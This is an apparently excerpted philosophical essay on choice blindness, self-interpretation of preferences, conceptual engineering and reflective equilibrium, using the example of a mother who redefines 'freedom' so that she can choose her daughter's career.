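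People noticed the swap straight away in only 13 per cent of these trials. Even counting those who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Most gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down, and some of the reasons couldn't have applied to their real choice. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

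Little depended on the choice between strangers' faces, and people would presumably notice if someone swapped something as important as their house or spouse. But Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found a similar effect with moral opinions in 2012. They gave 160 people a survey that asked how far they agreed with various moral statements, and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

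These experiments don't show that people always invent the reasons they give. Someone who chose a face for its smile can say so truthfully. But people who invent a reason don't seem to realize they are doing it, and listeners would have trouble telling an invented reason from a true one.

### Reading aims into past behaviour

In a later experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people who had accepted the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Their false belief that they had preferred it apparently changed their preference.

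In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) conjectures that people acquire many of their values in a similar way. They ask what goal would explain their past behaviour if it had been deliberate, then adopt that goal. Since the goal affects what they do next, repeating the process can make them more consistent. For example, someone who helps a neighbour a few times for no particular reason might conclude that they care about the neighbour, and from then on really do.

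This is only a conjecture, and Benson-Tilsen says even calling it a hypothesis may be presumptuous. He connects it with the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, and with the finding that people are more likely to put a big, ugly sign in their front garden if they have already agreed to a small one with a similar message. But people sometimes do the opposite and treat a good deed as permission to behave worse afterwards. They may also act consistently because they want to look consistent to others. Benson-Tilsen suggests testing this by checking whether people still pursue a goal in private, as they should if they have really adopted it.

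A more basic difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many goals. Benson-Tilsen suggests that infants, who pay special attention to snakes, might later take this attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but then asks why they wouldn't conclude that snakes are good to eat. Without an account of how people settle on one interpretation, the conjecture can explain almost any value after the fact, much as free redescription can explain almost any choice.

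### Should we believe "I meant that all along"?

Suppose someone shows Maurice that his preferences about holidays are circular, and he replies that he was worried all along about looking like a coward. He may well be right, since people often know their own reasons. But he might say the same thing just as sincerely if the worry had only just occurred to him, so his confidence tells us little about whether he is remembering the worry or inventing it.

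It would help to know what he said before anyone pointed out the conflict. If he had told a friend in the spring that he was afraid of what people would think of him for refusing another climb, he can't have invented that explanation to remove the circle in his preferences. Something he said before he knew which holidays were on offer would be stronger evidence, because people's views of their options can start to shift while they are deciding.

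The earlier suggestion of checking whether the explanation predicts his other choices works less well for this purpose. If Maurice comes to believe that he hates looking like a coward, that belief may lead him to start accepting frightening invitations. The explanation would then predict his later choices correctly even if looking like a coward had nothing to do with the original ones. To find out what he cared about originally, we should look at choices he made before he came up with the explanation, since later ones may only show what he cares about now.

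If he is booking next year's holiday, it may be enough to know what he cares about now. But if he asked his sister in January to book something for him, she needs to know what he meant then, and his explanation in June could mislead her even if he sincerely believes it.

Savage didn't need anyone to trust his memory in this way. He said openly that he had first preferred Gamble 4 and now preferred Gamble 3, and he gave his reasons for changing his mind.

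## When does a new meaning change the subject?

Ruth wants her daughter Clare to be free. She also wants to choose Clare's career, and she has chosen pharmacy, though Clare wants to be a chef. In the ordinary sense of "free", Ruth can't have both. Then she reads that real freedom means doing what is good for you. Ruth is sure that pharmacy is good for Clare, so she concludes that Clare will be free even if Ruth makes her study it. She still says she wants Clare to be free and still wants to choose the career, but the two no longer conflict.

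Maurice removed his conflict by describing a week at home more fully. Ruth has instead replaced the concept in which she states one of her values. To see what this costs her, suppose that pharmacy really would be good for Clare and that cooking would be bad for her:

| Outcome | Is Clare free in the old sense? | Is Clare free in the new sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Clare chooses pharmacy | Yes | Yes |
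| Ruth chooses pharmacy | No | Yes |
| Clare chooses cooking | Yes | No |
| Ruth chooses cooking | No | No |

In the old sense, wanting Clare to be free meant caring who made the decision. Ruth would have preferred Clare to choose pharmacy herself rather than be ordered to study it, but in the new sense Clare is equally free either way. Ruth also used to value Clare's freedom and Clare's good separately, so she could ask whether freedom was good for an eighteen-year-old. In the new sense they are the same value, so the answer is trivially yes.

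If Ruth has stopped caring who decides, she has given up a preference, and the new definition hides this. If she still cares, she still has the conflict but no longer has a word for it. Ruth would reject both descriptions and say that she now understands freedom better. People do sometimes improve their concepts, so her claim needs an answer.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that much intellectual work consists in replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves its purposes. He called this explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for a good replacement:

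- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though the two may differ considerably.
- **Exactness:** clear rules govern its use and connect it with other well-defined concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once used it for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out. It departed from the old one but was much more fruitful, because the animals it covers have far more in common and support many more generalisations. Carnap thought an explication could only be more or less satisfactory, not strictly right or wrong, because the old concept is too inexact to settle the matter.

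Ruth's definition isn't satisfactory. It is somewhat similar to the old concept, because people often choose what is good for them. But "good for you" is at least as vague as "free", so her definition is no more exact. It isn't fruitful either, because any general truth about freedom in the new sense was already a truth about what is good for people. It is simple, but Carnap considered simplicity the least important of the four criteria.

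A better explication might count the careers Clare could take up without anyone stopping her. If there are forty and Ruth rules out all but pharmacy, Clare's freedom falls from forty to one. This measure is crude but exact, and it makes Ruth's conflict clearer instead of removing it.

Assessing concepts and trying to improve them is now called conceptual engineering. Herman Cappelen points out in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020, edited with Burgess and Plunkett) that Carnap judged an explication by how well it served a particular purpose. Cappelen also cites W. V. Quine, who thought an explication should keep the functions that make an unclear expression worth bothering with, and could ignore the rest. Ruth's definition of "freedom" works well if her purpose is to stop feeling torn. But she didn't use the word for that purpose before, so serving it doesn't make the definition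 a good replacement.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that exact scientific concepts don't solve philosophical problems about everyday ones. In a passage that Belleri (2024) quotes in *‘You’re changing the subject’*, he compares Carnap's method to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Even an excellent textbook would not address what that person wants to understand.

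Ruth originally asked whether she could choose Clare's career and still leave her free. With the new definition, she can answer yes. But this only shows that she can choose a career that is good for Clare, which she never doubted. Strawson would say that she has changed the subject by answering a question about a new concept while claiming to have answered her original one.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, while special tools do particular jobs better. This reply works when the new question serves the purpose of the old one. If a father asks whether the bath is warm because he is about to put a baby in it, a thermometer reading should satisfy him. But Ruth wanted to know whether she would be taking something away from Clare by deciding for her, and her new definition doesn't help her find out.

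### Reforming definitions

Richard Brandt proposed something similar for ethics in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought the ordinary meanings of words like "good" and "rational" were too vague for analyzing them to be much use, so he offered what he called reforming definitions. A desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Something is good, roughly, if wanting it is rational in this sense.

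Peter Railton later developed this approach. As McPherson and Plunkett (2021) explain in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, he would define what is good for someone as what that person would want their actual self to want if they were almost all-knowing and perfectly instrumentally rational.

Under these definitions, Ruth could at least be wrong about what is good for Clare. If Clare has worked in a pharmacy and a restaurant, knows what each job pays, and still wants to cook, that is evidence that cooking is good for her. Ruth could no longer rely on her own opinion, but she might still claim to know what a better-informed Clare would want. Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers could use a similar claim to coerce people in the name of their "real" selves.

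Strawson's objection applies here too. Suppose Clare would want to be a pharmacist if she had vividly considered all the facts. She could accept this and still wonder whether pharmacy is good for her, or why the wishes of an imaginary Clare should guide her. David Velleman criticised Brandt's definition in 1988, and McPherson and Plunkett cite him for the argument that such definitions lose important parts of the role "good" plays when people deliberate.

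A defender of Brandt could say that Clare's further question is too vague to answer, and that his definition keeps whatever was clear in it. This reply is hard to assess without knowing what Clare still wants to find out. If she worries that she has overlooked some fact, Brandt's definition already covers it. If she wants to know why she should care what she would want, she is asking about something the definition takes for granted.

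Even a perfect definition of "good" wouldn't justify Ruth's definition of "freedom", because Clare might do exactly what she would want if she knew everything, and still have no say in what she does.

### Does the word still have the same function?

Sally Haslanger thinks a concept can stay the same while what it applies to changes. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019 draft), she gives the example of the metre, which people have defined at least six times since 1798, using different devices. Some of these definitions slightly changed its length, but they all served the same purpose of providing a stable and precise unit of measurement. We can therefore reasonably say the concept survived.

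She suggests the same could be true of marriage. The concept once applied only to a man and a woman, but it also had a role in a social system that organised intimacy, the care of children and shared households. When people extended it to same-sex couples, it kept that role.

For Haslanger, the function of something depends on which system we consider. Bees are pollinators in the system that produces corn and producers in the system that makes honey. So to apply her account to Ruth, we need to know what function the word "freedom" had in the family. If the family used it to mark the decisions that Ruth should leave to Clare, the new definition doesn't preserve that function. Under it, Ruth should hold back only when she thinks her choice would be bad for Clare, and she already had a reason to hold back in those cases.

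Ruth could describe the function more broadly by saying that the concept of freedom helps parents bring up their children well. The new definition might then preserve that function. Belleri raises this difficulty for all accounts based on function, because both broad and narrow descriptions can be legitimate. But this description is too broad to be much use. The concepts of health and education also help parents bring up their children well, and we wouldn't say that someone who replaced "health" with "education" was still talking about health.

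Cappelen has a more basic doubt, which is that people use the word "freedom" to promote freedom, disparage it or make fun of it, so he thinks the word's only stable function is to let them talk about freedom. Haslanger replies that concepts do more than pick things out, and that we can ask what role a concept has in a particular system without claiming it has only one. This seems enough for Ruth's case, because we know a fair amount about how one family uses the word.

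### Are they still talking about freedom?

Cappelen's own account relies on how we report what people say. Suppose two people say "Jill is smart" but compare her with slightly different groups. Their statements differ slightly in meaning, but we can still report that both said Jill was smart. Cappelen takes this as evidence that they are talking about the same topic. In the same way, people can go on talking about freedom after the word comes to apply to different things.

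Clare might tell a friend, "Mum says I'm free, and I say I'm not." This is a natural report, and it suggests that they disagree about a single topic. But suppose the friend speaks to a careers adviser who wants to know whether anyone is putting pressure on Clare. If the friend tells him that even Ruth says Clare is free, he will get the wrong idea, so the friend has to explain what Ruth means by "free".

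So the test's result depends on the conversation. Belleri gives the example of a man called Charles, who may be old for a golfer and old for a king. Two people who call him old, one comparing him with golfers and the other with kings, have said the same thing in one respect and different things in another. Cappelen accepts that such judgements depend on context, but this makes it hard to use them against someone who insists that Ruth has changed the subject.

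Even if Ruth is still talking about freedom, she may no longer have the preference she started with. An employer and a union can both be talking about fair pay and want very different things.

Cappelen also points out that words have effects apart from their meaning. Many supporters of same-sex marriage would have refused the same legal rights under a made-up name like "zwagglebuggle". Ruth benefits from such an effect, because "I want Clare to be free" sounds better than "I want Clare to do what I think is good for her".

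We can remove this effect with what David Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, which gives each sense of a word its own number. Let freedom₁ be making your own choices and freedom₂ be doing what is good for you. We can ask Ruth whether she wants Clare to have freedom₁. If she does, her conflict is back. If she doesn't, she has given up something she used to value. Cappelen argues that we shouldn't always replace old words with new ones, partly because a shared word helps people follow a debate over time. But Ruth can go back to saying "freedom" once she has answered.

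### Could Ruth have meant this all along?

Ball (2020), in *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*, argues that a surprising new definition need not change a word's meaning. He observes that when an opponent of same-sex marriage says the purpose of marriage is to produce children, supporters usually feel they need to respond, for instance by pointing out that elderly couples can marry. If the two sides meant different things by "marriage", the supporters could dismiss the claim as irrelevant. By contrast, someone who decides to call tails "legs" and then says that horses have five legs doesn't really disagree with people who count four.

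Ball concludes that both sides usually mean the same thing by "marriage". He then has to explain how a new definition could be correct if it contradicts what nearly everyone used to believe. He answers that what a word meant from the beginning depends not only on current usage but also on what people accept on reasonable grounds at the end of a debate. If they all come to accept that two women can marry, they can truly say that they used to be wrong about marriage. If they instead agree that they meant different things by the word, that can make it true that they did.

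One might reply that the two sides are negotiating over how to use the word. Ball agrees that people sometimes do this. When a newcomer to an Antarctic research station asks if it is cold, someone might point to the thermometer and answer "This isn't cold", to explain how people there use the word. But Ball doesn't think this explains why the claim about children seems to threaten the supporters' position. *Topics, disputes and 'going meta'* (2021) defends the more usual view against him by arguing that disputes about words can explain more than he allows.

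To apply Ball's account, suppose Clare says, "But I didn't choose it." If Ruth answers that people who follow a whim aren't really choosing either, she is treating Clare's remark as an objection, which suggests that they mean the same thing by "free". If Ruth instead says, "That's what you call freedom, but I call it something else", she has changed the subject.

Suppose Ruth argues for her definition. On Ball's account, it is correct if people come to accept it on reasonable grounds, and then her preferences never conflicted. But she can't settle the meaning of a word that everyone uses by persuading only herself, and Clare's agreement wouldn't count if she gave it only to keep the peace. While the debate remains unresolved, Ball's account doesn't settle whether Ruth's definition is correct.

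Even if Ruth won the argument, we would only learn what the word "freedom" means. Suppose Ruth had always let Clare pick her own school subjects, including some Ruth thought were useless. That would be evidence that Ruth cared about Clare making her own choices, whatever we should call it.

Ruth's past behaviour could also support her new definition. Ball discusses Jennifer Saul's example of people who say a democracy must be free of voter intimidation, but still call places democracies when they know voters there were intimidated. Perhaps Ruth always said that freedom meant choosing for yourself, but called Clare free when she took up the violin and out of control when she joined a band. The new definition would then fit how Ruth had really been using the word. Ball thinks the two standards in Saul's example are rival accounts of one concept, and that a person who notices the conflict has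 to resolve it. Ruth would likewise have to decide whether she had been wrong about what freedom is or unfair to Clare about the band.

Sarah Sawyer also thinks that a concept can stay the same while people's views change. As Belleri describes her account, a concept refers to something in the world, and only the beliefs that people associate with it change. On this view, Ruth has acquired a new belief about freedom, which could be false.

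### When does a break matter?

McPherson and Plunkett think there are several kinds of continuity that people can reasonably care about when a word changes its meaning. They list six, and Ruth's definition causes trouble with all of them:

| What people may want to keep | What happens with Ruth's definition |
|---|---|
| Successful communication | Ruth tells the school that Clare is free to study what she likes, and the school believes her. |
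| Disputes about substance, not just words | Ruth and Clare argue about whether Clare is free, even when they agree on who is deciding and why. |
| Accurate reports of what others said | Ruth says that Clare's grandmother "wanted her to be free", though the grandmother meant that Clare should choose for herself. |
| What the word represents | It applies to different situations whenever Clare's choices differ from what is good for her. |
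| What mattered when people used it before | It no longer marks who decides. |
| The usual inferences | "Clare is free, so she can leave the course if she wants" no longer follows. |

They propose that the interests of the people in the conversation should determine how much each of these matters and how much continuity is enough. Some people may mainly want the word "good" to keep guiding their decisions, while others may mainly want to keep discussing values without confusion. If Railton's definition preserved only one of these, the two groups could disagree about whether it changed the subject, and both could be right.

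So a change of subject is a serious objection when it destroys something people have reason to care about and nothing else makes up for the loss. Sometimes it isn't an objection at all. People who reclaim a slur, for example, may want to get rid of its old meaning. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) even suggests that the main goal of conceptual engineering should be to change topics for the better.

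Ruth could take this way out openly and say, "I no longer mind whether Clare chooses for herself. I only want what is good for her." Clare would then know what she was arguing against. Savage was similarly open when he changed one of his preferences about the gambles. But Ruth can't defend her definition as a welcome change of topic and also claim that she values Clare's freedom as much as ever.

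McPherson and Plunkett also point out that a new meaning can make someone's thinking more coherent and still change the subject. So the fact that Ruth's preferences now fit together is no evidence that they are still about the same things. This is true even if she made them fit by adjusting her principles and judgements to each other, as people do in reflective equilibrium.

Their proposal is harder to apply when someone changes a meaning in private. Ruth is then the only person in the conversation, and she mainly wants to stop feeling torn. McPherson and Plunkett accept that people with bad motives can influence what counts as the same topic. They answer that continuity of topic is only one consideration, so a change can preserve the topic and still be a bad idea. They also don't want to rely only on what mattered to earlier users of a word, who may have been confused about it. That is sensible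 for a public word, but Ruth claims to have kept a preference she already had, so what she cared about before has to count for more, even if she was somewhat confused.

Belleri doubts that any account can settle whether the subject has changed. Two people may say "The leaves are green", one meaning olive green and the other laurel green. They are talking about the same thing loosely speaking but not strictly speaking, so someone who defends a new definition can always appeal to the loose sense, and a critic to the strict one. She concludes that the usual objection is unfair because it doesn't specify which sense is relevant.

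The obvious remedy is to state the question first. *What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) argues that whether the topic stays the same depends on what we are discussing and what we are replacing. Ruth can use her new concept without changing the subject if she is asking how Clare's life can go well, but not if she is asking whether she may decide for Clare.

A new concept may leave the original problem unsolved even when it doesn't change the subject. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) considers this deeper version of Strawson's worry and offers a reply. Ruth has this problem, because even if we grant that she is still talking about freedom, she still has to decide whether to overrule her daughter.

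Mamin (2025) argues in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration* that some revisions must preserve the subject matter, which is an especially strong kind of continuity. Reinterpreting a preference is plausibly one of these revisions, because the person claims to want the same thing as before.

### Two things called freedom

Ruth's neighbour Tom also wants his daughter, Jess, to be free. She is eighteen and has a place on a four-year apprenticeship with a boatbuilder. Tom would like her to take it, but it would tie her down, and he has always said that young people should stay free. So he seems to have a conflict as well.

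When Tom thinks about why he values freedom, he finds two reasons. He wants Jess to make her own decisions because it is her life, and he wants her to keep her options open because she might change her mind. He had called both "freedom" and never needed to tell them apart. The apprenticeship is Jess's own decision. It closes off some options, but Tom valued those only in case she changed her mind, and she has spent three summers in the boatyard without losing interest. Once he sees this, he has little reason to feel torn.

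Tom can no longer give a single answer to "Will Jess be free?", but he can say that she will have made her own decision and will have fewer options for four years, which is all he wanted to know. Using separate names for the two kinds of freedom brings back Ruth's conflict but not his.

The accounts of what has to stay the same also agree more about Tom than about Ruth:

| What has to stay the same | Ruth | Tom |
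|---|---|---|
| The function of the concept | Lost, unless we describe it very broadly | Kept, because he still considers both things that he used the word to protect |
| The topic, judged by how we report what people say | The same in a family argument, but not when talking to the careers adviser | The same, and he can easily explain which kind of freedom he means |
| The meaning, which later agreement helps to fix | Undecided until others accept or reject her definition | Doesn't depend on others accepting a surprising definition |
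| Whatever the people involved care about | Lost for Clare, but not for Ruth if she only wants to stop feeling torn | Kept for both Tom and Jess |

Tom might still be wrong about his reasons, since people can invent them without noticing. But he can check them against what he did before the apprenticeship came up. If he let Jess drop history because it was her decision, and urged her to keep up maths only while she was unsure what to do next, he probably had both reasons already.

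Separating the two kinds of freedom may not resolve Tom's conflict. If Jess had discovered boats only last month, he would have good reason to worry about her options, and he would have to weigh that against letting her decide. Ruth would never face this kind of conflict under her definition, because whatever she thought was good for Clare would also count as Clare's freedom.

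## Does reflective equilibrium allow meanings to change?

Ruth could defend her definition of freedom by pointing to how she reached it. Her principles and her judgements didn't fit together, so she adjusted them until they did. Many philosophers think people should work out their views this way, and they call the result reflective equilibrium. Whether this defence works depends on what the method lets people adjust, and especially on whether they may change the meanings of their words.

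### From Goodman to Daniels

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that we justify rules by their fit with the inferences we accept, and inferences by their fit with the rules. On his account, we change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change.

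John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Start with considered judgements, which are those that people make confidently when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose.
2. Look for general principles that explain these judgements and extend them to new cases.
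3. Where a principle and a judgement disagree, change one of them.
4. Stop when they agree.

In the third step, people may change any judgement, even one as firm as that racial discrimination is unjust, which Rawls treated as only a provisional fixed point. The agreement they reach is also provisional, because a new argument can undo it.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, people mostly just make the judgements they started with more consistent. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, economics and personal identity. Ideally they would consider every relevant argument, but nobody can, so Rawls settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals.

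Daniels added that a background theory should have some support of its own. If people accept it only because of the judgements that already support their principle, it adds nothing to the case for that principle. Ruth's background theory is that real freedom means doing what is good for you. If she had accepted it years ago while thinking about gambling addicts, it would give her some independent reason to think Clare could be free as a pharmacist, but it gives her no such reason if she accepts it only because it lets her choose Clare's career.

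Philosophers disagree about how much weight the initial judgements should keep. Catherine Elgin thinks people need a reason to give them up, whereas Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons much of what they believed. Ruth could use DePaul's version to defend a change of values, but she says hers haven't changed.

### Preferences instead of judgements

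Goodman and Rawls were writing about judgements. If three judgements can't all be true, at least one is false, and people have a reason to find out which. But preferences can conflict without any of them having to be false, as when Maurice's preferences about holidays ran in a circle.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth should fit principles to their intuitions, as a statistician fits a curve to data, when they could just do whatever seems best in each case. He considers two common answers and finds both inadequate. People might like being coherent, but then coherence is one preference among many, and others could easily outweigh it. Or they might want to avoid money pumps, in which someone with cyclical preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. But breaking the cycle means giving up a preference they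 cared about, and the prospect of saving a dollar doesn't tell them which one to give up.

Carlsmith also distinguishes circular preferences from plans that nobody could carry out. Someone with circular preferences can still choose from every pair of options, but nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it. Ruth's original conflict involves a plan that nobody could carry out, because either she or Clare will have the final say about the career, and they can't both have it however "free" is defined. Ruth therefore has to resolve the conflict whether or not she cares about coherence.

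He is uneasy about reinterpretation as well. In a conversation he imagines, one speaker prefers having a moderately happy child to having no child, and having no child to having a very happy child who needs a very expensive operation. But if a moderately happy child were already born and the operation were available, the speaker would feel obliged to pay for it, and so would prefer to pay. The other speaker suggests that having a child and refusing the operation is a different outcome, because it includes a broken obligation. The first speaker worries that if they keep reinterpreting the options, the demand for transitivity will have content only when its defenders want it to, which is the emptiness problem again.

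To use reflective equilibrium on preferences, we therefore have to assume a few things that Rawls could mostly take for granted:

- People can state their preferences clearly enough to compare them with a principle.
- They have some reason to want the two to fit, such as needing guidance in new situations.
- Their initial preferences deserve some weight, even if they aren't evidence of any moral truth.
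- We can tell which preferences are considered ones. Rawls's test needs changing here, since it excludes judgements from which people stand to gain or lose, and a great many preferences are about exactly that.

### Brun on changing concepts

Brun (2022) argues in *Re-engineering contested concepts* that reflective equilibrium allows meanings to change. He imagines a theorist who starts with commitments such as "Iceland is a democracy", "democracies have voting systems" and "a democracy is not a theocracy". Together these show which concept of democracy she is using. She then gives up some commitments and adds others to fit a political theory. Her final commitments belong to a new concept, which replaces the old one in her theory, so the process includes an explication in Carnap's sense. Brun thinks this is often necessary because the concepts people start with can be vague, ambiguous or inconsistent.

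If people could change anything they liked, reaching equilibrium would be trivial. They could delete a few inconsistent commitments and call the rest a theory, so Brun requires a theory with virtues such as simplicity and broad scope. They could also pick any theory and adopt whatever follows from it. To prevent this, Brun requires the final commitments to respect the initial ones, which means that people must have a suitable explanation for each revision. For example, someone might give up the view that all and only citizens should vote because they were never sure of it and it stood in the way of a more systematic theory.

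Brun's example of a change that goes too far is a theory on which a society is democratic if its government decides in the people's best interest. He says this might be an account of beneficial government, but it isn't a theory of democracy, because accepting it would mean giving up firm commitments, such as the view that the people must take some part in political decisions.

Ruth has done almost the same thing to "free". One of her initial commitments was that Clare isn't free if Ruth chooses Clare's career. She can't say she gave it up because she was never sure of it, since she felt torn only because she believed it. She could say it stood in the way of something she wanted, but that explains the revision without justifying it. She also isn't developing a theory, and Brun limits his account to people who are. For instance, he excludes relabelling torture as "enhanced interrogation".

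Brun also explains how people who end up with different concepts can still have a real disagreement. He borrows Carnap's test of whether each person can predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases. They need to pass it only at the start of the inquiry. Before Ruth read about real freedom, she and Clare could each have predicted that the other would call a prisoner unfree and a student choosing her own course free, so they had a shared starting point. But Brun warns that people easily talk past each other if they use one word for both the initial and the final concept, as Ruth does.

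This leaves a lot to judgement, because Brun doesn't say exactly how good an explanation has to be or how many revisions are too many.

### Scoring a position

A formal model that Brun helped to develop does put numbers on a position. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, start with a pool of sentences on some topic, the negations of those sentences, and a list of which sentences follow from which. A position consists of a person's commitments and a theory, both drawn from the pool. It gets three scores:

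- **Account** measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. A position loses a full point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each implication that the person isn't committed to.
- **Systematicity** measures how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- **Faithfulness** measures how many of the initial commitments survive. A position loses a point for each one that the person has dropped or now denies, but new commitments cost nothing.

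To get a score for account or faithfulness, we divide the lost points by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, and call the result x. The score is then 1 − x². For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues combine the scores like this:

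total = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The person starts with some commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest total. They then keep that theory and pick the commitments that give the highest total. They repeat the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because each change raises the total and there are only finitely many positions. It stopped at the best position in 95 per cent of 500 runs from random starting commitments in a pool of seven sentences.

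### Two ways out for Ruth

Suppose Ruth starts with three commitments:

1. "I should see to it that Clare does what is good for her."
2. "I should choose Clare's career."
3. "Clare should be free."

Ruth is sure that pharmacy is good for Clare and that Clare won't choose it herself, so for her the second sentence follows from the first. In the ordinary sense of "free", the second sentence contradicts the third.

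She could resolve the conflict by denying that Clare should be free. Her theory would then match her commitments perfectly with the first sentence as its only principle. But she would have given up one of her three initial commitments, so her faithfulness would be 1 − (1/3)², or about 0.89.

Alternatively, she could redefine "free" as doing what is good for you. The third sentence now follows from the first, just as the second does. Her theory implies all three sentences, and she still accepts every sentence she started with:

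| Ruth's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three sentences and the conflict | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0.961 |
| Denies that Clare should be free | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.989 |
| Keeps only Clare's freedom and denies the rest | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.956 |
| Keeps all three sentences and redefines "free" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

The redefinition gets a perfect score, and putting more weight on faithfulness would only increase its lead over giving up the commitment to freedom. Denying that Clare should be free lowers Ruth's score by about 0.01 when faithfulness has a weight of 0.10, and would lower it by nearly 0.06 at a weight of 0.50. Redefining the word doesn't lower her score at either weight.

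The third row does badly because it keeps Clare's freedom by denying two other sentences, and the model counts all sentences equally. Ruth might care more about Clare's freedom than about the other two together. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that weights for commitments would be easy to add. Weights would help if Ruth were choosing between the second and third rows, but they wouldn't remove the last row's advantage.

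### Does the model allow the redefinition?

The model doesn't allow the move in the last row. Beisbart and colleagues fix the pool of sentences, and what follows from what, before the process starts. Ruth's definition removes the contradiction between her second and third sentences and makes the third follow from the first. She has therefore replaced one version of the model with another, and the model has no rule for comparing totals across versions.

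The model can represent some of the changes in meaning that Brun describes. For example, a theorist who stops calling Iceland a democracy is using the word a little differently, and the model can represent that as a dropped commitment. But it can't represent a change in what follows from calling a country a democracy.

So anyone who applies the model has to decide what the sentences mean before calculating anything. To compare Ruth's two routes fairly, we can give freedom₁ (making your own choices) and freedom₂ (doing what is good for you) separate sentences in the pool. Ruth started out wanting Clare to have freedom₁. Her theory now implies that Clare should have freedom₂ and shouldn't have freedom₁. Ruth has lost one initial commitment from a pool of four, so her faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94. Her new commitment to freedom₂ doesn't raise this score, even though both commitments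 use the word "freedom".

The loss now shows up, and that is the important change. The exact size of the penalty doesn't mean much. It is smaller than before only because the pool is longer, and Ruth could shrink it further by adding sentences about Clare's hobbies.

Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for valuing faithfulness to people's initial commitments. Those commitments may have some credibility, and they fix the topic. Measuring faithfulness by counting sentences serves neither purpose if the sentences no longer express the same commitments.

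Ruth might still bring in her definition as a background theory. The model deals only with narrow reflective equilibrium, but Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the list of what follows from what could include inferences that rely on background theories. If the list relied on her definition, there would be no contradiction from the start. The calculation would not test whether her definition was any good, so we would need Daniels's requirement of independent support to challenge it.

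Tom's case is easier. Brun follows Carnap in asking people to clear up obvious ambiguities before they start theorising. Tom would start with a separate sentence for each of the two things he called freedom, and he would lose nothing because he wants both.

### Bad rules that pass the test

A position can be in equilibrium and still be wrong. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett drew on experiments on how people reason to object that Goodman's account would justify plainly invalid rules of inference. Suppose a gambler thinks a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row. He accepts this as a general rule and is happy with every bet that follows from it. His rule and his inferences agree, but the chance of tails is still one half.

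Cohen (2012), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, takes the opposite view. He argues that any standard for judging everyday reasoning must itself rest on ordinary people's intuitions, much as a grammar rests on what native speakers find acceptable. Stein, in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, explains that if the same intuitions determine both the correct rules and people's underlying ability to reason, that ability must match the rules. Experiments could then show that people make slips, but not that their underlying ability is faulty.

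The comparison with grammar works less well for coins. It is hard to see what English speakers could be wrong about if nearly all of them accept a sentence as grammatical, but gamblers will lose money on the rule about tails even if nearly all of them accept it. Cohen could answer that the gambler has other intuitions, for instance that a coin has no memory, and that a simple and consistent set of rules covering all his intuitions would leave out the rule about tails.

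Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can give a similar answer. The gambler has considered only his own rule and his own bets, and he might change his mind if he also considered probability theory. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. T. M. Scanlon goes further and accepts that someone might search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles they reach. This reply is sensible, but it means Ruth can't defend her definition just by pointing out that everything now fits.

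The coin's behaviour can show that the gambler's rule is wrong, but nothing comparable can show that a preference is wrong. Even so, Ruth's claim that she wants the same thing for Clare as before can be false.

### Where does the method belong?

Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks that philosophers use the method far too widely. He argues that it needs a separate justification in each field, and he finds only a few fields that have one:

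- **Grammar:** a language is a tool for communication, so its rules can't differ too much from what its speakers find correct.
- **Political institutions:** Rawls wanted institutions that would be stable, and people are more likely to cooperate with principles that seem reasonable to them.
- **Logic, in part:** people can't apply rules of inference well unless the rules mostly make sense to them. But rules that make sense can still lead to false conclusions.

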